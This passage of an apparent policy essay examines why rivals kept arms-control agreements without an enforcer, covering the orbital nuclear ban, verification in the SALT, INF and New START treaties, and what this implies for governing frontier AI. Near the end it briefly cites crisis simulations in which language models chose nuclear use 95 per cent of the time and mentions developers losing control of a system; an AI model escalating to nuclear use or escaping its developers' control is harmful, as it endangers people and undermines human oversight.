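The simplest explanation for the restraint is that bombs in orbit were a poor weapon. They cost more than missiles on the ground, were less accurate and could reach their targets only at certain times. On this view, the two governments promised not to do something they were not going to do anyway. Trager similarly argues that the chemical and biological weapons conventions were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought other weapons more effective, which also made monitoring compliance less important.

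The timing supports this explanation. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and the United States followed in 1958, but neither had put a bomb in orbit by 1963, so the agreement cannot have caused that early restraint. China had nuclear weapons from 1964 and launched its first satellite in 1970, but it joined the Outer Space Treaty only in 1983. There is no sign that it put a nuclear weapon in orbit between 1970 and 1983. China had a small arsenal and few launches, so this is only modest evidence.

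The opposing view is that a government may build a weapon it does not want because it fears its rival will build one first. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called this a "grim game" in 1962. On this view, the agreement mattered because it gave each government a reason to believe the other was not building such a weapon.

These views differ on whether each government would have kept nuclear weapons out of orbit regardless of what its rival did. In 1962 Gilpatric said publicly, on behalf of the Kennedy administration, that the United States would put them there if the Soviet Union did. He may have been bluffing to deter Moscow. If he meant it, American restraint depended on Soviet restraint, so a Soviet promise was worth having even though orbital weapons were poor weapons.

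#### Options the military wanted to keep

Some American officials wanted nuclear weapons in orbit, though for missile defence rather than bombing. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff hoped for wording that would allow small ones. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon planned a missile defence with nuclear-armed interceptors in orbit. The State Department concluded internally that this would violate the new treaty, because the weapons would stay in orbit and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

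This is the best evidence that the agreement constrained anyone. The State Department could rule the system out because Dean Rusk had insisted four years earlier that the ban cover all nuclear weapons. But this evidence does not prove that the United States would otherwise have built the system, because the plans may never have been firm, and cost or technical problems could have stopped them.

#### What FOBS shows about Soviet motives

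The Soviet Union clearly valued the ability to attack from the south, since it built 18 silos for it and continued its tests after signing the treaty. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that Moscow treated the ban mainly as a matter of wording and claimed that a partial orbit complied with it. That suggests Soviet leaders cared about appearing to keep the agreement, but it does not show that the agreement changed their weapon. They had begun testing the missile in 1965, before the treaty existed, and a partial orbit was the quickest way to reach the target.

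FOBS also gave the Soviet Union most of what a bombardment satellite could offer. The missile could approach from an unexpected direction, but it stayed in a silo until launch, so technicians could service it and its crew could fire it at any time. The Soviet Union therefore lost little by not stationing bombs in orbit.

The American reaction is better evidence for the view that the agreement calmed fears. In November 1967 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had a weapon that might develop into a true orbital bomb, which could have started a race. McNamara told the public that the Soviet Union was still within the treaty, and the United States did not build an orbital bomb. Without the treaty, he would have had to reassure Congress another way. He might have managed it, since the United States could already retaliate with missiles and submarines.

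#### Weapons that nobody banned

Both countries also built non-nuclear weapons against satellites, which no treaty prohibited. The main Soviet system, which Stein describes, was Istrebitel Sputnik ("satellite destroyer"). A rocket put the interceptor into orbit, where it approached its target, found it with onboard radar and exploded nearby. Work began in 1961, and the system was in service from 1978 to 1993. Soviet designers also considered mines that would wait in orbit for a signal from the ground. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test platform for an orbital laser weapon, but it turned the wrong way, fired its engines and burned up over the Pacific. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites in 1985 with a missile fired from a fighter aircraft.

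A nuclear explosion in orbit also damages the satellites of the country that set it off, while a conventional interceptor destroys one satellite. This explains more simply than the ban does why states built the weapons they had left legal and not the one they had prohibited.

The evidence suggests that neither superpower would have built a large force of orbital bombs in the 1960s even without an agreement. The agreement probably had a small effect. It gave American officials a legal argument against nuclear-armed interceptors, made it easier for Washington to stay calm about FOBS, and would have made it more embarrassing for the Soviets to launch a single bomb for prestige. Historians cannot determine from the archives how much these effects mattered, because Soviet records on the subject are thin and nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

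### Why the weapon may be more attractive now

The purpose of an orbital nuclear weapon has changed since the 1960s. Stein argues that Russian planners now want to destroy large groups of satellites, including commercial ones such as Starlink, because they expect the American military to use them in a war. He says Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence with interceptors in orbit, gives them another reason. Anti-satellite interceptors can destroy a few valuable satellites, but they are a slow and expensive way to attack thousands of cheap ones.

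This change weakens the reasoning for accepting the ban without inspection. American officials had assumed that a few hidden bombs would not matter and that a useful force would be too large to hide. But a single weapon could be enough to disable satellites over a wide area.

The radiation would also damage Russian and Chinese satellites, and Russia could explode a warhead in space without stationing one there, so it is harder to explain why Russia would risk a public violation of the treaty. But if Russia has built such a satellite, its decision whether to launch it will test the treaty better than any choice made in the 1960s, because this time a party may want the weapon.

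### Two other bans

Governments agreed on two related bans in the next few years. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, like the ban on bombs in orbit, is preventive arms control, in which states give up a weapon before anyone has deployed it. The treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons, or launchers for them, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Parties may observe each other's activities there, but there is no inspectorate.

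There is no known violation of the Seabed Treaty, but the parties gave up very little by keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union already had missile submarines, which can move and hide, while a launcher on the seabed would stay in one place and be difficult to maintain. France never joined the treaty and does not appear to have put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor either. This suggests the treaty was not the main reason for the restraint.

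The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The ban was only partly preventive, because both superpowers had already produced these weapons. President Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw little need for biological ones.

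The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and included Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992.

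Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. If his account is accurate, fear of the United States continued to drive the Soviet programme after the agreement, because the convention gave neither side a way to check the other's laboratories.

| Ban | Did a party want the weapon? | Could it hide enough to be useful? | Known record |
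|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Not much | Probably not, since a bombing force needed dozens of satellites | No known violation |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Hardly at all | Perhaps | No known violation |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes, in laboratories that looked civilian | Large secret violation |

The comparison shows that rivals can keep a ban without inspectors, but can also break one on a huge scale without being exposed quickly. Signing a ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted biological weapons and could hide them. Because it had both the motive and the ability to hide the weapons, these three cases cannot show which matters more.

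A treaty can also have an effect even if some states violate it. Trager argues that the Biological Weapons Convention has probably made biological weapons less important, because hardly any government now claims to have them and scientists cannot admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have built without the treaty.

A nuclear anti-satellite weapon would make the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit more like the ban on biological weapons. Russia may see a real use for one, and a single satellite that looks like any other could be enough.

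## How can rivals keep an agreement that no one stands above them to enforce?

Neither superpower badly wanted nuclear weapons in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty is weak evidence that rivals can keep an agreement to give up something they want. The missile treaties they signed between 1972 and 2010 are a harder test, because Washington and Moscow both valued long-range missiles and had built many of them. They still agreed to limits that no court or police force could impose.

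### Why enemies might want the same limits

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the theory behind those treaties in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) quotes their central claim, that the military relation with potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides gain if they avoid a war neither wants, spend less on the arms competition and limit the damage if war comes anyway. Schelling and Halperin therefore treated arms control as part of military strategy, and it could mean fewer weapons, more weapons or only different ones.

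Schelling had made much of the case a year earlier in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay later reprinted in *Daedalus* (Schelling, 2005). He argued that this common interest does not depend on trust. Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. Modern rivals can rely on a simpler threat, that each will hold back only as long as the other does.

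One example is the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had signed anything or could inspect the other, but each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The pause ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement only while both sides prefer mutual restraint to the consequences of ending it.

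Schelling also thought that informal limits had to be simple. A halt to all tests would last longer than a halt to tests of certain sizes at certain altitudes, because each side could recognise a violation without arguing about definitions. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit had the same advantage once Dean Rusk insisted that it cover small weapons as well as large ones.

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that the common interest does not exist today, because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order while China and Russia want to overturn it, so they cannot agree on what stability means. But an agreement requires only that each government prefer having the limits to not having them, even if their goals differ. Soviet leaders signed missile treaties while hoping to change the international order a great deal.

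Jervis points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that states may arm against each other even if all of them would like to keep things as they are. No authority above them can enforce their promises, and a state that keeps its promise while others break theirs may face disaster. So each government needs a reason to think its rival would lose by cheating.

### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

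Game theorists often represent this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states choose whether to hold back or to arm. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both arm. A state that arms secretly while its rival holds back gets 5, and the rival gets less than 1. In a single round, arming is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both arm and get 1 point each instead of 3.

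Repetition can change the result, because a state that cheats now may suffer for it later. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one point in the next round. If *d* is 0.9, a state cares nine-tenths as much about the next round as about this one. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating after *k* rounds and then arms permanently.

- A state that always holds back gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − d).
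- A state that cheats gets 5 in each of the first *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which adds up to (5 − 4dᵏ)/(1 − d).

Holding back is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. With *d* at 0.9, d⁶ is about 0.53 and d⁷ about 0.48. The agreement can therefore hold if cheating goes unnoticed for six rounds, but not seven.

The longest delay the agreement can survive shrinks quickly as the gain from secret arming grows. If secret arming is worth 20 points a round, dᵏ must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89, so the delay can be at most one round.

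| Points per round from secret arming | Lowest dᵏ at which restraint pays | Longest tolerable delay if d = 0.9 | Longest tolerable delay if d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 10 rounds | 21 rounds |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 10 | 0.78 | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 round | 2 rounds |
| 50 | 0.96 | None | None |

Rivals can tolerate some delay in detecting a violation, as long as they catch it before the cheater has gained more than it stands to lose. Negotiators can help by improving detection, or by choosing limits that make a small violation worth little. Ten hidden missiles add little to a permitted hundred, but they would give a country a large advantage if every other country had given up its own. For this reason, Schelling warned that arms races might become more violent if they started from very low levels.

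The calculation also assumes that there are later rounds. If one successful cheat ends the contest, the winner never suffers retaliation, so only the risk of being discovered before succeeding can deter a cheater. Suppose a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success in each round and, if it fails, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it. The probability that the programme succeeds before the rival notices is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 27 per cent. Even if the rival's chance of noticing rises to 90 per cent, the cheater still wins about 11 per cent of the time. A government that expected a permanent victory might accept those odds.

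By the 1970s, each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing an attack, so neither could win by hiding a few dozen extra missiles. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on this mutual vulnerability and on parity, a rough equality of strength. He warns that an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint.

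### The transparency–security trade-off

A government that wants to prove it is not cheating could let its rival inspect it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do so because access that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses. The same trade-off between transparency and security troubled the Baruch Plan.

Schelling had noticed both sides of this problem in 1960. Suppose each superpower felt safe as long as its rival had no more than twice as many missiles. If each knew the other's numbers, both could stop at a modest level, but if they had to guess, both might build without limit. But convincing evidence of the numbers might reveal the missiles' locations, which an attacker would want to know.

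Coe and Vaynman turn the idea into a model. One state might arm in secret, and another watches it. Any agreement has to meet two requirements:

- the watching state must have a good enough chance of noticing a violation, or cheating will pay;
- the watching state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or outbuild its rival than to keep the agreement.

Transparency requires a minimum level of access, but security limits how much the watched state can allow. If satellites and spies already provide the minimum, the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a "closed deal", with no inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", in which the watched state provides access. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is below the security limit.

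In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always find an acceptable agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so it would have lost nothing by signing. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, and that governments must also fear what else honest inspections would reveal.

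The difficulty of inspection depends on the weapon and the country. A factory that produces material for nuclear bombs is large and works slowly, so inspectors need to visit only a few sites. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and resembles ordinary work with explosives, so inspectors might need to search many military bases. The same visit also reveals more about a secretive government than about an open one, because outsiders know less about the secretive government beforehand.

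#### Battleships and palaces

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies or newspapers would report it. Governments could not agree on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspections might have solved that problem, but the British Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

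After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had to verify that Saddam Hussein had given up Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The organisation responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct the visits that could have shown this. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

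Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because the inspections they demand would expose too much. This explanation fits the 1963 quarrel over test-ban inspections but does not account for politicians who would oppose any agreement.

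### Treaties that satellites could check

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on their strategic weapons but failed to agree. Eight years later, in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which allowed each side to count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles, so a freeze no longer locked in a large American lead. Both changes helped, but they happened over the same period, so it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

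SALT I produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against those missiles, because a country with good enough defences might strike first and hope to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left. Its rival would then want more missiles to get through those defences.

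Negotiators chose to limit things that satellites could see. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each country to defend two areas, each with a radius of 150 km and no more than 100 launchers. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one area each. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them little use for guiding a national defence. The treaty also banned mobile launchers and launchers that could reload quickly, because they would have made launcher counts misleading.

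In Article XII, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, including satellites, and not to deliberately hide things from them. The Soviet Union had tolerated American spy satellites in 1963 without putting anything in writing, and in 1972 it accepted them in a treaty, though only for checking what the treaty covered. According to a State Department account reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of checking the agreements without access to the other side's territory.

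The two governments created a Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes. Their representatives could use it to raise suspicious activities, exchange information and agree on how to dismantle weapons. The commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), but it gave each government a private place to ask for an explanation before deciding that the other had cheated.

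Resolving a violation could take years. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle it. The delay was long, but one radar did not give the Soviet Union a national missile defence, and the United States could have responded long before the Soviet Union built one.

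The Interim Agreement relied on satellites for verification. They could count silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the agreement limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted their missiles with several warheads each, and their warhead arsenals grew while the agreement was in force.

### Treaties that needed inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many were small and carried on trucks, which could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Coe and Vaynman report that American officials eventually realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter American factories and might have learned about stealth technology.

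The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem by inspecting less. Washington proposed continuous monitoring at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials accepted that the Soviet Union might still hide some missiles. In Moscow, political leaders concluded that their generals objected to inspectors mainly because visitors would see waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but would not change the balance of power.

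The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. It assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, so inspectors could calculate an upper limit on warheads from the number of missiles. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors counted the warheads directly. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, they could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. The host country could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them, so inspectors learned little beyond the number.

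New START set three limits for each country, which NTI (2021), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 deployed warheads;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, so the real number of weapons could exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year and required both governments to report where their weapons were and when they moved them. A fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that the governments updated a shared database every six months and that inspectors visited to check the declared figures. An inspector who found two warheads on a missile declared to carry one would have found a violation without searching the whole country. NTI's *Treaty between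 the United States of America and the Russian Federation* adds that the two sides exchanged technical data from up to five missile test flights a year.

The United States and Russia both met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline. To do so, the United States had to cut weapons it wanted to keep, as did Russia in some categories. This makes New START better evidence of restraint under an agreement than the ban on bombs in orbit.

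### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Americans and Russians inspected each other's missiles, while states without nuclear weapons have accepted inspection by an international agency. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. They consent to routine inspections once, through the treaty and a safeguards agreement, rather than before each visit.

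The agency sets its detection deadlines by a calculation much like the one in the repeated game. It aims to detect the loss of enough separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb within about a month, because a state could quickly turn that material into a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is about a year.

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites around the world but has little power to punish violations. Its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they volunteer. The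 agency's history is therefore poor evidence that rival great powers would accept international inspection of their most valuable technology.

In theory, an outside inspectorate could remove the trade-off between transparency and security by looking at everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report violations and to keep other secrets from spies, and the reported CIA penetration of the inspections in Iraq is a good reason for doubt.

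The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 reflected the same concern. IAEA inspectors closely monitored Iran's reactors and uranium enrichment plants, but the deal did not give them similar access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran would have rejected a deal that closed it, because visits to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. That fear was realistic, since the United States and Israel later tried to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Perry World House. Those efforts had not ended the programme by 2026.

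### How the treaties ended

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | The same, with a commission for disputes | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Mutual inspection and factory monitoring | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
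| START, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Mutual inspection and data exchange | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | The same, at lower levels | 18 inspections a year and data exchange | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |

The ABM Treaty had no time limit, but it had a withdrawal clause like that of the 1963 test ban treaty. A country could leave by giving six months' notice and explaining why. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left exactly six months later. He wanted defences against smaller states that might acquire missiles. Russia could not stop him, and the day after the American exit it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a warhead treaty that had never taken effect.

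Openly leaving a treaty is less dangerous than secretly violating it, because the notice period gives the other side time to prepare, while a hidden violation may give the cheater a head start of several years. But the right to leave also means that a treaty lasts only as long as the party that values it least still finds it worth keeping.

The INF Treaty ended through both cheating and withdrawal. The United States formally accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. After years of fruitless talks, the Trump administration gave notice in February 2019 and left the treaty in August. Satellites and intelligence had detected the violation, but the United States could only tolerate the missile, match it or leave.

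The American Academy of Arts and Sciences accepts that Russia has skirted or broken several agreements, even when it could have left them legally. It argues that American verification and timely responses nevertheless helped prevent Russia from gaining a clear military advantage. Preventing such an advantage is a reasonable standard for success, since no treaty without an enforcer can guarantee that no party will cheat.

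New START failed in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. On 21 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The treaty had no clause allowing this, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no one could compel Russia to admit inspectors. Russia said it would still respect the limits on weapons, but without the treaty's means of checking them, each side had to rely on satellites and intelligence again.

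New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while Russia and the United States worked on a replacement. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump rejected the offer. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

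### Nuclear arms control at the end of 2026

No treaty now limits the number of American, Russian or Chinese long-range nuclear weapons, and as of December 2026 the three countries are not negotiating one. Nuclear arms control more broadly is also struggling. Perry World House notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. In March, President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal.

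On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping talked for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, at the first summit among the three countries' leaders. In their four-point statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no limits on those weapons, and Lotz (2026) reported in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that they set no timetable for talks.

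Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five recognised nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Kimball writes that the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

China's position may have shifted slightly. It has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in the statement Xinhua released before the meeting. But Trump told Fox News the same morning that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, and he called that "a hard thing". Xi's omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. China and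 the United States had last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

A third major nuclear power also makes parity harder to define. The United States and the Soviet Union could each accept rough equality with the other. If two of three rivals each insisted on at least as many weapons as the other two combined, both could be satisfied only if the third had none. China's arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so equal limits would either let China build up or require very deep cuts from the other two.

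The declaration also shows how the three governments regard global authority. In another point, aimed at the International Criminal Court, they called the principle of state consent "of paramount importance". In his opening remarks, Trump spoke of protecting national sovereignty from "rogue globalist organizations". Any agreement among these governments in the near future will almost certainly rely on their own means of checking compliance and responding to violations.

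Kimball proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to put additional warheads on existing missiles. They could use satellites to check much of the freeze on missiles and bombers, but not the promise about warheads, because technicians can add warheads inside a closed silo. Under New START, inspectors could open a missile and count its warheads, but none has done so since 2020.

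## In what ways is AI like a bomb in orbit, and in what ways not?

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union gave up orbital nuclear weapons, which neither had deployed and which had no civilian use. AI in 2026 is already sold worldwide, and the American and Chinese militaries both want more of it. The table compares a nuclear weapon in orbit, as the two governments saw it in 1963, with today's most capable AI models.

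| Feature | Nuclear weapon in orbit, 1963 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | No state had put one up | Yes, though the systems that people fear most do not |
| Military value | Low | High, for hacking, intelligence and drones |
| Civilian value | None | High, in many industries |
| Can a rival count and locate it? | Satellites yes, but not a bomb inside one | Large data centres yes, but not copies of a finished model |
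| Who builds it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| How many can build it? | Two states | A few companies at the frontier, but many people can adapt published models |
| How fast does it change? | Over years | Over months |
| Does it endanger its owner? | Yes, if it explodes in space | Perhaps, if its developers lose control of it |

The closest AI equivalent to the orbital ban would be a ban on something nobody has built, such as a system that surpasses people in every field. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that such a system could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with scale, as many leaders of AI companies expect. Other researchers are more sceptical. Unlike the orbital ban, a ban on such a system would require companies to give up products, because each step towards it produces a model they can sell.

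AI already has military uses that governments would be reluctant to give up. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls current models the most powerful hacking weapons ever created. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and relies heavily on AI to find targets.

Segal also notes that private companies hold most of the ability to develop new models and much of the knowledge about their weaknesses. Two governments could promise in 1963 to keep bombs out of orbit because they owned all the bombs and rockets. To make a similar promise about AI, each government would also have to control its companies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a partial precedent because it makes governments responsible for private operators in space, but there were hardly any when it was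 signed.

Companies can also put a model beyond anyone's control by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then posted its weights for anyone to download. No government can recall the downloaded copies in the way that a state can dismantle a missile.

McGuire writes that AI models double in capability every four months. The Outer Space Treaty took 17 months from President Johnson's proposal to entry into force. At McGuire's rate, models would become about 19 times as capable in that time. By the time negotiators had carefully defined a dangerous model, companies might have moved on to a different kind.

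### Two tests for dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask two questions about technologies with both military and civilian uses. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. The answer depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other.

The other question is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy, because this determines how much else an inspection would reveal. An inspector counting battleships at a shipyard may also learn about the other ships there, while one at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's army.

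| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Best prospects: satellites before 1970, long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 |

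Vaynman and Volpe applied these tests to 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, and found five cases in the dead zone. Only one of the five, biological weapons, led to an agreement, the convention without inspections that the Soviet Union secretly broke.

Within a few years, it became hard to tell which spacecraft could serve as weapons. From the 1970s, space stations and shuttles could manoeuvre close to other spacecraft for many purposes, and a vehicle that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify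 a comprehensive ban, because spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might expose American secrets. Talks had failed twice by then and failed again later in the decade.

The classification of early satellites as easy to recognise needs qualifying, because American officials admitted they might miss a single disguised bomb. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1966 American report that it would be "extremely difficult to conceal such a program", but a whole programme is much easier to spot than one bomb.

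#### AI as a whole

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military model may look exactly like a civilian one until someone examines its code, and that code might reveal the workings of many other military and commercial systems. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

The prediction is plausible for a general limit on military AI, but it goes beyond their evidence. They deliberately excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as one of these enabling technologies. They say that most of the excluded technologies would also have fallen into the dead zone, and that states never agreed to limit them, but they add that states had little to gain from such limits. If governments come to fear advanced AI, they will have more to gain from limiting it, and the record of microprocessors or fuel pumps will be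 a poor guide.

#### AI in nuclear launch decisions

The tests give different results for narrower targets. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers a single use of AI, so its target is not spread throughout the economy. But outsiders cannot see whether a command system contains AI, and no nuclear power would let a rival inspect it.

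The promise therefore depends on neither government wanting to break it, which makes it the closest AI equivalent to the ban on bombs in orbit. Both governments have good reasons to keep humans in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites simulations of international crises at King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Perry World House thinks AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear domain than in other areas. McGuire doubts the success will spread, calling nuclear launch "a class of one" because there is no other military capability where both sides would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

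#### Very large training runs

If a limit on very large training runs applied to every run above a certain size, inspectors would not have to decide whether the resulting model was military or civilian. Dean Rusk simplified the orbital ban in the same way when he insisted that it cover every nuclear weapon, whatever its size or purpose. Satellites can also help find data centres large enough for such runs.

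Such a rule would make large training runs more like warships, which outsiders can recognise but owners do not want inspectors to study. Both countries would give up civilian benefits as well, and the rule would miss any dangerous model that developers could train below the limit.

Another option, suggested by Vaynman and Volpe, is to restrict how states use a technology instead of whether they possess it. A government can notice an attack on its power grid without inspecting anyone's models. But it can respond only after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if the danger is a system that its developers can no longer control.

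### Do rivals have to be equals?

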